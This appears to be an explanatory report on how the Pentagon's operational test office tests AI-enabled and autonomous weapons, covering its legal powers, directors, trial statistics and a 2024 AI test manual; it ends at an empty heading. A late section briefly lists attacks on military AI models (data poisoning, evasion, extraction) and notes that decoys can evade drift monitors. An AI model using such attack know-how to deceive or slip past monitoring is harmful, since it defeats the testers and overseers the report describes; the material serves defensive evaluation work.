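# Pentagon test and evaluation leadership for AI-enabled and autonomous weapons

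## Who tests American weapons, and why AI is hard to test

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, oversees combat-realistic testing for the US Department of Defense. The armed services plan, pay for and carry out the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for the larger programmes, monitors the tests, and tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether the weapons are fit for combat.

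The Pentagon separates three kinds of testing. Developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system, checks whether it meets its technical specifications and finds faults. Operational testing checks whether the system helps typical users do their mission under realistic combat conditions. Live fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. A model that recognises targets can do well on a laboratory's images in developmental testing and still be of little use to a tired crew in fog.

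### The Director's legal position

Section 139 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, governs the post. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must choose without regard to party and solely on fitness for the job. The President can remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons.

The Director is independent of the people who buy weapons. The Director consults the under secretaries for acquisition and for research and engineering, but neither they nor any other acquisition official has authority over the Director or the Director's staff. The Director can report views directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary without anyone's clearance. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not otherwise take part in it, presumably so that the official who judges the finished weapon did not help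 develop it.

The office is not fully independent of the Secretary. The law entitles it to enough staff and money, according to PolicyRisk's summary in *Title 10, §139*. But in May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Most of the Director's leverage comes from section 4171 of the U.S. Code. Operational testing of a major programme cannot start until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many copies of the weapon the programme must buy for testing. When the tests end, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary, the two under secretaries and the congressional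 defence committees. The committees must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary, along with any comments the Secretary adds. The Department cannot make the final decision to move from low-rate initial production, the small first batches, to full-rate production until the committees have received the report.

This gives the Director power over timing and information but no veto, because even a damning report satisfies the law. The rule holds up mass production but not first use. If the Department puts a weapon into operation before the full-rate production decision, the Director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. Some weapons never reach such a decision. Military Times noted that the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding, falls outside the office's formal mandate. However, section 139 lets the Director designate a programme as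 major, which brings it under the rules on test plans and reports.

Two more provisions of section 4171 affect AI testing. The first bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of their own product, except in jobs that the Secretary plans for them to do in combat, and bars a contractor who helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. This constrains testing when only the developer knows how it trained the model. Under the second, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the operational test required before full-rate production.

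The Director must also send the Department's leaders and Congress an annual report by 31 January. The public had long been able to read these reports online, but in August 2026 the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

### Who does what

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction that Douglas Schmidt approved as director of the Pentagon's operational test office, divides most of the testing work. It provides for a joint oversight list of programmes that get closer attention from the Pentagon. The operational test office manages the list and adds programmes for operational and live fire testing, while the under secretary for research and engineering adds programmes for developmental testing. The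 services' operational test agencies run the tests, and they report directly to their service chiefs rather than to the officers who run the programmes. Schmidt's *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies* lists agencies for the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, plus one that tests whether systems can work together.

DOT&E relies on other organisations for test ranges and analysts. Congress set up the Test Resource Management Center in section 4173 of the U.S. Code, and the Center's Director reviews the budgets of the major test ranges, according to PolicyRisk's *§4173 Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center*. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E planned to work with the Center on test capabilities that every part of the Department could use. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, supplies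 analysts and holds DOT&E's test data. Because the Institute holds the data, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, asked in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) whether the Department needs its own repository.

Many official documents since September 2025 call the Department of Defense the Department of War, and in autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, attributed the office's new name to an order from President Trump that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

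| Body | Part in testing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Approves operational test plans for major programmes; reports independently on results; reviews live fire testing | U.S. Code |
| Developmental test office, under research and engineering | Approves developmental test strategies for the largest programmes on its list; advises on the others | Department of Defense |
| Test Resource Management Center | Reviews budgets and spending for major ranges and test facilities | PolicyRisk |
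| Operational test agencies | Plan and carry out operational tests for their own services | Department of Defense |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Issues guidance and methods for testing AI; helps develop common tools | Department of Defense |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Gives the operational test office analytical support and manages test data | GAO |

### Directors since 2017

The dates below come from the office's own list, DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present*.

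| Head of the office | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Behler | Director | 11 December 2017 – 20 January 2021 |
| Raymond O'Toole | Acting | 20 January 2021 – 20 December 2021 |
| Nickolas Guertin | Director | 20 December 2021 – 19 December 2023 |
| Raymond O'Toole | Acting | 20 December 2023 – 7 April 2024 |
| Douglas Schmidt | Director | 8 April 2024 – 9 January 2025 |
| Raymond O'Toole | Acting | 10 January 2025 – 28 May 2025 |
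| Carroll "Rick" Quade | Performing the duties of Director | 28 May 2025 – 23 March 2026 |
| Amy Henninger | Director | 23 March 2026 – present |

The starting dates of the confirmed Directors match four other records: the Department of War's official biography, *Robert F. Behler*; DOT&E's notice, *The Honorable Nickolas H. Guertin was sworn in* (2021); TechConnect World's conference biography, *HON Dr. Douglas C. Schmidt*; and DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Officials without Senate confirmation ran the office for about 29 of the 99 months between Behler's arrival and Henninger's. Schmidt, who put much of the current policy into force, was Director for nine months. Both he and Henninger had backgrounds in computing. He was a professor of computer science at Vanderbilt University, and her doctorate in computer engineering had an emphasis on AI. Henninger had also worked for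 the Institute for Defense Analyses and for the operational test office, as its senior adviser on software and cybersecurity.

### Four things a test has to establish

The 2024 instruction defines the four qualities that the Director's reports assess. The examples below involve an imaginary small armed drone that uses a camera and a trained model to find armoured vehicles.

- Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit with the system can carry out its missions against an enemy who interferes. For the drone: does a platoon that has it stop more armoured vehicles than one without it, when there is smoke and radio jamming?
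- Operational suitability is the degree to which troops can put the system into the field and keep it working there. Reliability, maintenance, training and safety all count. A drone that finds every tank but needs a software engineer beside it at each launch is effective and unsuitable.
- Survivability covers whether the enemy can detect and engage the system, how badly a hit damages it, and how quickly it recovers. If jamming cuts the drone's link, does it resume the mission or fly into a hillside?
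- Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy its target or stop it from doing its job, with damage to anything else taken into account. The drone may strike a tank squarely and leave it able to drive and shoot.

Section 4172 of the U.S. Code sets a separate condition for survivability and lethality. Before going beyond low-rate production, major systems that protect their users in combat need realistic survivability testing, and major munitions and missiles need lethality testing. The Secretary of Defense can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

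The statute is written for hardware. It describes survivability testing as firing munitions at a system loaded for combat, with the main emphasis on casualties among its users. An uncrewed drone has no user on board, so on a plain reading the survivability rule covers it only if the Secretary designates it. An enemy might also defeat a trained model without firing anything, by painting a pattern on a roof or corrupting the training data. The Department of Defense's instruction goes further than the statute and includes cyberattack, electromagnetic attack and AI-based threats in the tests where they apply.

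### What AI changes

An AI-enabled system uses AI for some or all of its operation. An autonomous system has authority to make decisions without human intervention. The categories overlap, but a simple mine acts on its own without AI, and an image-recognition tool may only advise a human analyst. Most of the difficulties below come from machine learning, though autonomy makes the consequences worse because no one can catch an error before the system acts on it.

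In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, so a tester can read them, trace each one to a requirement and choose cases that probe its limits. The developer of a learned model chooses only the training data and the procedure, and training produces a rule for telling a tank from a bus that is spread across millions of numbers. A tester can't read the rule from those numbers and has to infer the model's behaviour from samples.

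Test planners have always kept tests affordable by inferring how a weapon will perform between the conditions they test. A gun that shoots straight at one kilometre and at three, for example, will very likely shoot straight at two. This reasoning is less reliable for learned models. A model may recognise a vehicle from the front and from the side but miss it at an angle in between, for reasons its developers cannot explain. A model trained on summer images may also do badly in snow, and an enemy who discovers which features it relies on will change them, for example by repainting vehicles. In her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, Henninger noted that the adversary often iterates faster than the United States does.

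Section 4171 puts a single decision after a single body of tests, which suits a ship or a howitzer. But a developer can retrain an AI model in days, and a model frozen before the test remains the version that was tested only until its first update. Henninger described the systems now coming to test as ones that "evolve rapidly, even after fielding", and Schmidt made the testing of "weapon systems built to change over time" one of his five priorities. In a review of test policy, GAO called for repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users, and the Department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

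The last difficulty is that results depend on how much operators trust the machine. An operator who trusts a drone too much will approve whatever target it proposes, and one who trusts it too little will switch it off or check every image until the target has gone. A test of the model alone can't show how human and machine perform together, which is a strong argument for the legal requirement to test with typical military users. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, expects simulations and exercises to be key to building operators' trust in semi-autonomous combat aircraft. Exercises also need to show operators the aircraft's failures, because more trust is an improvement only where the aircraft is reliable.

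### An illustration: 299 trials without a failure

To illustrate the standard arithmetic with an invented requirement, suppose that the imaginary drone is allowed to mistake a civilian lorry for a military vehicle in fewer than 1% of encounters, and that the testers want 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

If the drone's true failure rate were exactly 1%, it would pass any one trial with probability 0.99, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. The testers need enough trials to push that figure below 0.05. It is 0.05004 at 298 trials and about 0.0495 at 299. So if the drone passes 299 trials without a failure, either its failure rate is below 1% or it was lucky, since a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would do this less than one time in twenty.

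If the plan allows for one failure, the number of trials rises to 473. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures. Good systems can also fail the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Ten passes over the same lorry on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to ten. The 1% figure also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 299 trials took place in snow, and none failed, they would rule out only failure rates in snow above about 9.5%, at the same confidence. A unit deploying to the Arctic would have to rely on that weaker figure. To establish the 1% standard separately in three terrains, by day and by night, with and without jamming, testers would need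 twelve sets of 299 trials, or 3,588 in total.

Statisticians can reduce the number of trials needed. The 2024 instruction calls for design of experiments, which spreads trials over combinations of conditions so that each one informs several comparisons, and for Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with the results of later tests. A separate manual from the same year covers AI. But getting by with fewer trials depends on results in one condition revealing something about another, and that assumption is less reliable for learned models.

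Retraining undermines the result more than a change of weather does, because the 299 successes came from the old model. A new version trained to cope with snow may make mistakes in the desert that the old one did not. The instruction requires testers to review earlier data that later hardware or software changes may have affected, but how much of it still counts is a matter of judgement. If they cannot justify keeping any of it, they will need 299 new trials every month for a developer who retrains monthly. Simulation could provide that many trials at low cost, but by law the operational test before full-rate production cannot rely on simulation alone. If the simulator depicts snow as the developer wrongly imagined it, a model with the same mistake will pass.

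## The first plans for testing AI, from Behler to Guertin, 2017 to 2023

Pentagon testers had trouble with conventional software and a late simulator before they had to deal with AI models that developers retrain every few weeks. Robert Behler, then the Director, described these problems with the F-35 fighter in DOT&E's *FY 2020 Annual Report*. The Joint Simulation Environment, the only place short of actual combat where testers could set the aircraft against modern threats in realistic numbers, was more than three years behind schedule. Pilots had to fly 64 missions in it before Behler could write the report that the law requires before full-rate production. The F-35 would then get new software every six months, and Behler worried that the test plans did not appear to collect enough flight data to confirm that the simulator still matched the aircraft.

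### Behler's warnings

Behler wrote mostly about software and cybersecurity. He mentioned AI as one of several new technologies, alongside hypersonic missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and quantum systems. In DOT&E's *FY 2018 Annual Report* he argued that testers could no longer rely on manual trials of a whole platform. He wanted automated tests they could repeat after every code change, simulations that run faster than real time, and operational testers working with developers from the start. Two years later he wrote that combining developmental and operational tests could cut the time to field a major weapon by as much as 40%, and cited work on the B-21 bomber among other programmes. He did not explain how he reached that figure.

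He noted that the Department had tested and fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades. His one specific commitment on autonomy was to standards for testing them, which he said DOT&E was developing under Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. His introduction to the fiscal 2020 report does not mention these standards. DOT&E reported a finished policy on testing autonomous systems in fiscal 2024, two Directors later.

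After visiting several test ranges, Behler concluded that they suited older threats. He later added the "admittedly unscientific observation" that most dated from around the Second World War and had changed little since the 1980s. He commissioned the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study whether the ranges would be adequate for 2025 to 2035. The public part of the study came out in December 2021, and DOT&E summarised it as finding that the ranges would need dramatic changes in the future. But Behler had assigned autonomous systems and AI to a second part, which he planned to classify.

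Testers also lacked instruments. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2018 *T&E Resources*, those testing counter-drone weapons needed more GPS trackers and high-speed cameras. They also struggled to tell whether jamming had worked, because a drone can lose its sensors and therefore fail its mission without visible damage. For swarms, they would need smaller instruments and a way to measure how the drones affect one another.

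Behler worried most about a shortage of people. The services' operational test agencies had more than 30 unfilled posts in cybersecurity testing, almost a fifth of their positions in that field. In DOT&E's *FY19 Introduction* he wrote that, until someone developed automated tools for detecting anomalous software, testers would need more people with deep cyber expertise. By 2020 he had concluded that testing and managing systems built on AI required "a skillset that does not exist in DoD today". He did not think the Department could build it internally, because private companies would always pay more. He proposed a network of university researchers the Department could call on as needed.

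He also wanted software that monitors itself. Behler observed that a pilot has gauges for almost everything on an aircraft except the health of its software, and may learn of a software fault only when something catastrophic happens. Self-monitoring is harder for a learned model. A monitor can detect a crash or an intrusion, but when a model labels a bus as a tank with high confidence, the software is running as built and the monitor has no malfunction to detect.

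### The Test Resource Management Center and the $10 million for AI tools

Concern about the upkeep of test ranges is older than Behler's reports. It led to the creation of the Test Resource Management Center in 2002 and a requirement for direct funding of test facilities, according to the background notes in the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2021 *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Nickolas Guertin*. The committee wrote that the concerns remained almost 20 years later.

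The Center had an early chance to invest in AI testing. The 2019 defence appropriations act gave DOT&E $150 million to modernise testing in fields that included AI, machine learning and robotics, and DOT&E and the Center drew up the investment strategy together. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from fiscal 2020, lists $57 million for directed energy, $55 million for hypersonics, $28 million for big-data analysis of next-generation aircraft, and $10 million for "Autonomy / Cyberspace". The last item paid for autonomous tools that test other systems by imitating cyberattackers, which do little to help testers evaluate autonomous weapons.

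In fiscal 2019 the Center had also proposed spending $10 million on tools to stress-test AI algorithms that fuse data. It found few workable ways to develop them, and in fiscal 2020 the money went to directed energy and big-data projects. The obstacle in this case was a lack of methods, although officials usually blame weak test capabilities on a lack of funds.

The Center's other joint work with DOT&E in these years was mostly about ranges and threats. The Center was due to take over a full-size target drone that imitates an advanced fighter, whose first prototype crashed in October 2020, and was developing an investment plan for space testing. In fiscal 2023 the two bodies provided a collection of software, test data and automated tools for testing cyber capabilities quickly, but neither this collection nor the other two projects was a method for testing a learned model.

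### O'Toole and Guertin before the Senate

Raymond O'Toole became acting Director when Behler left. He had been the office's principal deputy since February 2020, according to his biography from NDIA (2023), a defence industry association. On 28 April, O'Toole submitted his *Acting Director Dr. Raymond O'Toole SASC Statement for the Record* (2021) to the readiness subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to the committee's later summary of his testimony, the office had limited civilian staff to oversee programmes and limited expertise in important emerging technologies and advanced digital tools. O'Toole also testified that virtually none of the programmes DOT&E had assessed in fiscal 2020 could survive the relevant cyber threats.

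Later that year, the committee asked Nickolas Guertin, the nominee for Director, about the staffing problem. Guertin had worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where he had learned about automated testing and building AI into systems that change over their lifetime. He replied that the Department appeared to lack the capacity and expertise to test autonomous and AI-enabled systems at the scale and frequency they would need, though he acknowledged that he did not yet have a full picture. He promised to analyze the workforce's skills and add courses in AI and machine learning.

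Guertin's most developed answer on autonomy was about simulation. He wrote that to trust an autonomous system, testers have to know how it responds to many circumstances and to combinations of them, and that testing all of these in live trials alone would cost too much and take too long. Ten conditions, such as light, weather and terrain, with three settings each make 59,049 combinations. He therefore wanted a "virtual range". He also pointed out that safety and success can conflict. A vehicle that manoeuvres around every hazard never reaches its objective, so developers have to set a threshold for reacting, and the right threshold differs from one mission to the next.

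He did not expect simulation to replace live testing. He thought that checking the simulator for a new technology might take more live data than a first assessment of the system itself. He expected later versions to need less live data, because much of the earlier data would still apply. That is reasonable for a ship's radar, but much less so for a retrained model.

To handle rapid updates, Guertin proposed that follow-on testing no longer be one "big bang" event. Software would record data during operations, and testers would build up evidence as it came in. This fits AI better than anything Behler had proposed, but it depends on finding out afterwards what the system should have done. If a drone ignores a hidden tank, the mistake goes unrecorded unless someone else finds the tank.

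He also said that a system can meet its requirements and still fail its users. The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a successor to the Humvee, met its payload requirement, but the requirement measured weight and not space, and crews had to store equipment in unsuitable places. An AI model could likewise meet a required accuracy score and still fail its users if the score counted every error equally.

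Guertin told the committee that DOT&E relied heavily on the Institute for Defense Analyses. A DOT&E civilian reviewed and approved everything the Institute and similar organisations produced, and Guertin meant to continue this practice. The Institute's analysts also attended tests. Behler reported that when the pandemic restricted travel in 2020, some tests went ahead without them or without the responsible DOT&E officer. Relying on the Institute gave a small office access to specialists it could not hire itself, but left it vulnerable to breaks in contract support, such as the one in 2025.

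### Guertin's strategy and the AI tasks

Guertin became Director in December 2021 and published a strategy in 2022. The plan for carrying it out, published in April 2023, divided the work into five "pillars": testing the way the military fights, speeding up delivery, improving survivability, testing "weapon systems built to change over time", and developing the workforce (DOT&E, 2023). The fourth pillar covered AI, along with conventional software and digital twins, which are detailed computer models that continually receive data from the physical system they represent.

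Under the AI part, testers were to monitor fielded models for drift, meaning behaviour that can change when real-world data differ from the training data. They also had to demonstrate "with confidence" that AI systems were responsible, ethical, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This second aim is much harder to turn into a test. Testers can count missed targets, but they can't measure whether a targeting aid is inequitable until someone decides what an inequitable one would do. Guertin's staff recognised this, and their first task included research on how to turn the Department's ethical principles into requirements that testers could verify.

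The first task was to identify the research that the office still needed, including requirements for AI red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The second was to write policies, standards, metrics and a risk-based framework, and publish them as a Department manual. The plan gave few details on how to do this. It included brainstorming sessions in 2023 to support "the three actions outlined below", but listed only two actions. Its suggested measure of progress, "resolution of shortfalls necessary to test AI", did not specify which shortfalls or how many. This was a first version of the plan, and agreed measures were to follow in 2024.

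### Alexander's briefing

Kristen Alexander, DOT&E's Chief Learning and Artificial Intelligence Officer, explained the programme to an industry audience on 18 October 2023. In *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023), she identified the main risk as the services fielding AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. The Director has to report on whether testing was adequate, but in late 2023 the office was still working out the standard for AI, and defining it was Alexander's first research priority.

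Her other priorities were requirements for systems that change over time, perhaps in real time; measures of ethical and accountable behaviour; and cyber testing, including AI red teams. She also described a risk framework with eight steps, from "define" to "monitor and adapt". Each step matched a stage in the cybersecurity risk process of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which made sense because Pentagon programmes already know that process. However, a risk management process sets out when a programme should assess its system, but not how many trials are enough.

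DOT&E planned to apply the framework first to an uncrewed underwater vehicle and to improve it with each attempt. Alexander's other pilot cases were attacks on AI, the Army's light Robotic Combat Vehicle, and cognitive electronic warfare, which uses AI to recognise and respond to enemy signals. To support this work, the office was building a "harness", a shared software environment where testers could try tools and metrics and train. One slide included a question to put to the organisations involved, "Why have previous efforts failed?" The briefing gave no test results for any of the four cases.

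### The methods that university researchers proposed

Much of the technical work came from a group of ten research organisations led by Virginia Tech, and Alexander was one of its sponsors at DOT&E. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) reported on the first year in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*. They reviewed published research, interviewed specialists, and made recommendations on training data and on monitoring systems once they are in use. They also looked at how to evaluate a model when testers know little or nothing about its algorithm, as is common for government testers.

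*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a journal paper that carries DOT&E's affiliation, explains that AI researchers have developed many ways to test models but usually assume that the people who build a model also test it. In military purchasing, the company holds the training data, and the Department may have no right to see them. The Department may also have sensitive mission data that would improve the model but cannot be shared with the company.

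The paper also describes where ordinary software testing fails. Testers of conventional code often measure coverage, the share of lines or branches that their tests have run. In a neural network, most inputs run the same lines of code, so testers learn very little from full coverage. DeepXplore, a research tool, instead counts how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. A second tool, DeepTest, changes the brightness, contrast or rotation of real images to look for errors. DeepXplore needs access to the inside of the network, which the developer may not grant. DeepTest's approach is more practical for an outsider, though a darkened photograph of a road is only roughly like one taken at night.

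The order of the training data and the network's random starting values both affect the trained model, so a developer who repeats the training may get a different one. Testers therefore can't assume that one model's test results apply to another just because the developer trained both by the same method.

As a remedy, the paper proposes combining evidence from the whole life of a system. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work at different levels of realism, or "fidelity", and their results are seldom analyzed together. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues worked on Bayesian methods for combining such results. One standard technique, the power prior, gives each earlier trial a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much the analyst trusts it.

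Take the imaginary drone again, with its 1% limit on mistaking civilian lorries for military vehicles. Suppose it makes 5 mistakes in 1,000 simulated encounters and 4 in 100 live ones. If *a* is the weight on the simulation, the combined estimate of its error rate is roughly

(4 + 5*a*) / (100 + 1,000*a*).

| Weight on each simulated trial | Estimated error rate | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
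| 1 (as good as a live trial) | 0.8% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 2.25% | No |
| 0 (ignored) | 4% | No |

The drone can pass or fail on the same data, depending on the weight the analyst chooses. Analysts can estimate the weight from how well the two sets of results agree, and here the large gap between 0.5% and 4% would suggest a low weight. But with only a handful of live trials, the gap might not show up. Combining evidence can save many trials when the simulator is good, though testers still need enough live trials to find out whether it is.

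The multi-fidelity paper offers a perspective based on a literature review and an illustrative example in which computer vision detects enemy targets, but it does not report an operational test of an actual weapon. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues intended to move on to case studies of real programmes in their second year. Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, covered a wider set of projects, including cognitive electronic warfare, the robustness of an optical sensor, and a tool for exploring how well a dataset covers the conditions of interest. Another project was on hierarchical scoring, a family of methods that grade errors by how far the wrong answer is from the right one. Confusing two types of tank would lower a model's score less than confusing a tank with a bus, which partly provides the measure of mission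 success that Guertin had asked for.

### What the office delivered

DOT&E's literature review found many tools for detecting drift, simulating attacks and explaining a model's outputs. But at the end of fiscal 2023, five years after Behler had promised standards for autonomy, the office concluded that testers still knew too little to judge properly how well AI-enabled and autonomous systems perform in operations, or whether they behave ethically. The table compares the plan's targets with what DOT&E reported for fiscal 2023 and 2024.

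| Task and fiscal year | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs, 2023 | An example evaluation of an AI system, with gaps identified | Literature review; research on test design, attacks on computer vision and hierarchical scoring |
| Research needs, 2024 | A plan and resources for closing the gaps | The test harness, with worked examples; a workshop on troops' trust in AI |
| Policy and metrics, 2023 | A draft manual | A guide to best practices |
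| Policy and metrics, 2024 | Formal guidance, with its use shown on an AI-enabled programme | Policies on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, ready for publication |

The office made the most progress on documents. DOT&E reported that by the end of fiscal 2024 it had finalised the policies that led to the Department's manual on testing AI, so the second task was nominally close to schedule. The office showed the least progress on the demonstration on a programme. Neither year's account names a weapon programme that had used the new guidance or describes a case in which a new method found a fault that older methods had missed.

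The shortages that Behler and O'Toole had described persisted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Guertin, while Director, still saw too few experts in AI, automation and data management. The *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, called for modern test infrastructure and a trained workforce. When DOT&E sent Congress its next annual report in January 2025, testers still lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). DOT&E expected its new manuals to help, but said that testers would also need more resources.

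## The written rules for testing AI, 2024 and 2025

On 9 December 2024, a month before Douglas Schmidt left office as Director, DOT&E issued its general instruction on operational and live fire testing, along with five manuals. One of the manuals, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In a keynote that November, DOT&E (2024) had named AI, software, cyber and simulation as four main challenges for testers. It argued that the side able to improve its software most quickly and reliably would have the advantage in future conflicts.

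The manual applies to all the services and every purchasing route, including the middle tier of acquisition. Programmes on the oversight list need the Director's approval to depart from it. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026, lists the manual as still in force and unchanged. *DoW Issuances* shows that the general instruction was also unchanged in late August.

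The manual sets no required scores or minimum number of trials. In 2023, Kristen Alexander had made defining an adequate test DOT&E's first research priority, but the manual leaves the definition to the services' operational test agencies. Its two example measures are how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment.

### Four kinds of dataset

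The manual's most concrete rules are about data. They divide the data into four sets and restrict who may see the last one.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers; testers must also have access |
| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and adjust their training settings | Developers; testers must also have access |
| Test | Measures what the finished model can do | Developers and testers share it |
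| Independent test | Measures operational performance on cases the model has not met | Testers keep it from the developers |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other three. It must be realistic, include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and allow for faulty inputs. If a developer trained the imaginary drone's model on summer photographs, the independent set would need new ones, some photographs taken in snow, and perhaps a few from a damaged camera.

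An independent test set becomes a little less independent each time developers learn what kind of image their model failed on and retrain it, even if they never see the images. The manual mentions enlarging the set over time, which helps only if testers can add images as fast as the developer retrains. Testers also don't control the set alone. They and the programme manager, who wants the system to pass, jointly appoint a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test data.

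Programme managers must also give testers the training data, the trained model and its technical specifications. Companies often hold the data, so this requirement helps only if the contract gives the government rights to the data. Air Force officials told GAO that testers rely on acquisition officials to obtain data and models, and that this had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended contract terms that make companies disclose which parts of a system use AI, to help avoid "hidden AI" that testers and users don't know is there.

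### Why the mix of images matters

The manual requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Precision is the share of its detections that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it detects.

Suppose testers show a model 1,000 images, of which 100 contain a target. The model finds 90 of the targets and raises 30 false alarms on the other 900 images. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, and its precision is 90/120, or 75%.

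Now suppose that only 10 images in 1,000 contain a target, as might happen on a quiet stretch of road, and that the model's error rates stay the same. The model would find 9 of the 10 targets and raise about 33 false alarms on the other 990 images.

| | 100 targets per 1,000 | 10 targets per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 30 | 33 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | About 21% |
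| Accuracy | 96% | 96.6% |

The model hasn't changed, but nearly four out of five of its alarms are now false. Accuracy has gone up slightly, because most images are empty and the model is usually right about those. An operator who has to check every alarm would probably soon stop trusting the model. To get precision back to 75%, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 33 to 3.

This is a strong reason for the manual's rule that the independent test data must resemble operations. But when targets are rare, a realistic mix requires many images. Testers would need 10,000 to include 100 targets. They can instead use a set with extra targets, measure recall and the false alarm rate, and calculate the precision to expect at the real frequency of targets. This works only if they know that frequency and if the images without targets are as confusing as those the model will process in the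 field. A false alarm rate measured on pictures of empty desert, for example, would be far too low for a town full of lorries.

### Testing the model, the system and the crew

The Department of Defense's rules are looser for testing a model on its own than for testing the complete system. Tests of the model "may include" checks on its security, safety, bias and stability, including under attack. Tests of the model inside the system "must include" its interaction with other components and with the people who use it. This fits the purpose of operational testing, but a programme could skip separate tests of the model and find the model's faults late.

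Some faults appear only in the complete system. A model that runs well on a developer's servers may need compressing to fit a drone's small processor, and the manual requires testers to consider how compression affects it. When a system contains several models, testers have to consider each one and their combined results.

The manual gives three examples of up-to-date test methods. Differential testing gives similar models the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, so it can miss mistakes the models share, as they may if trained on the same data. Fuzz testing uses random and unexpected inputs. Combinatorial testing covers interactions between conditions. With ten conditions of three settings each, about 15 well-chosen trials can include every possible pair of settings, while testing every full combination would take 59,049. The smaller set would expose a model that always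 fails when snow and low light coincide, but it might miss one that fails only when a vehicle is also half hidden.

For the human side, testers measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They also evaluate whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including outside its expected operating conditions, and whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. With the imaginary drone, testers could mix wrong target proposals with right ones and count how many of each the operator approves.

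The manual defines one of these measures, workload, as the amount of work the system can handle, whereas human factors specialists normally use the term for the demands on the operator. A drone could do well on the manual's measure and still exhaust its crew. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could reveal the problem.

Testers must also evaluate whether a system follows the Department's ethical principles for AI. Guertin's staff had planned research on making these principles testable, but the manual defines equitable systems only as fair and unbiased, with no way to measure either. Three months later, CNAS recommended that policy offices work with engineers to turn principles such as equitability into performance parameters. It also suggested sharing case studies so that testers could build the kind of experience they already have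 with crewed aircraft.

### Attacks, and monitoring after fielding

Live fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself. The manual lists data poisoning, which manipulates the data used to train or test a model; evasion, which deceives a model in use; interrogation, which queries a model for information; and extraction. Security researchers generally use "extraction" to mean stealing a model or its training data, often through repeated queries. The manual's glossary instead defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, which many AI tools ordinarily do, so a tester who relied on the glossary would not know what attack to carry out.

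After a system is fielded, the test organisations must help monitor it and make it possible to detect changes in its input data quickly. The manual suggests automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a way to return to an earlier version. The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests.

One advantage of monitoring for changed inputs is that software can compare new images with the training data without knowing the right answers. But it detects unfamiliar conditions rather than the model's errors. A good decoy tank looks just like the tanks in the training data, so it would fool the model without setting off an alert.

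### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

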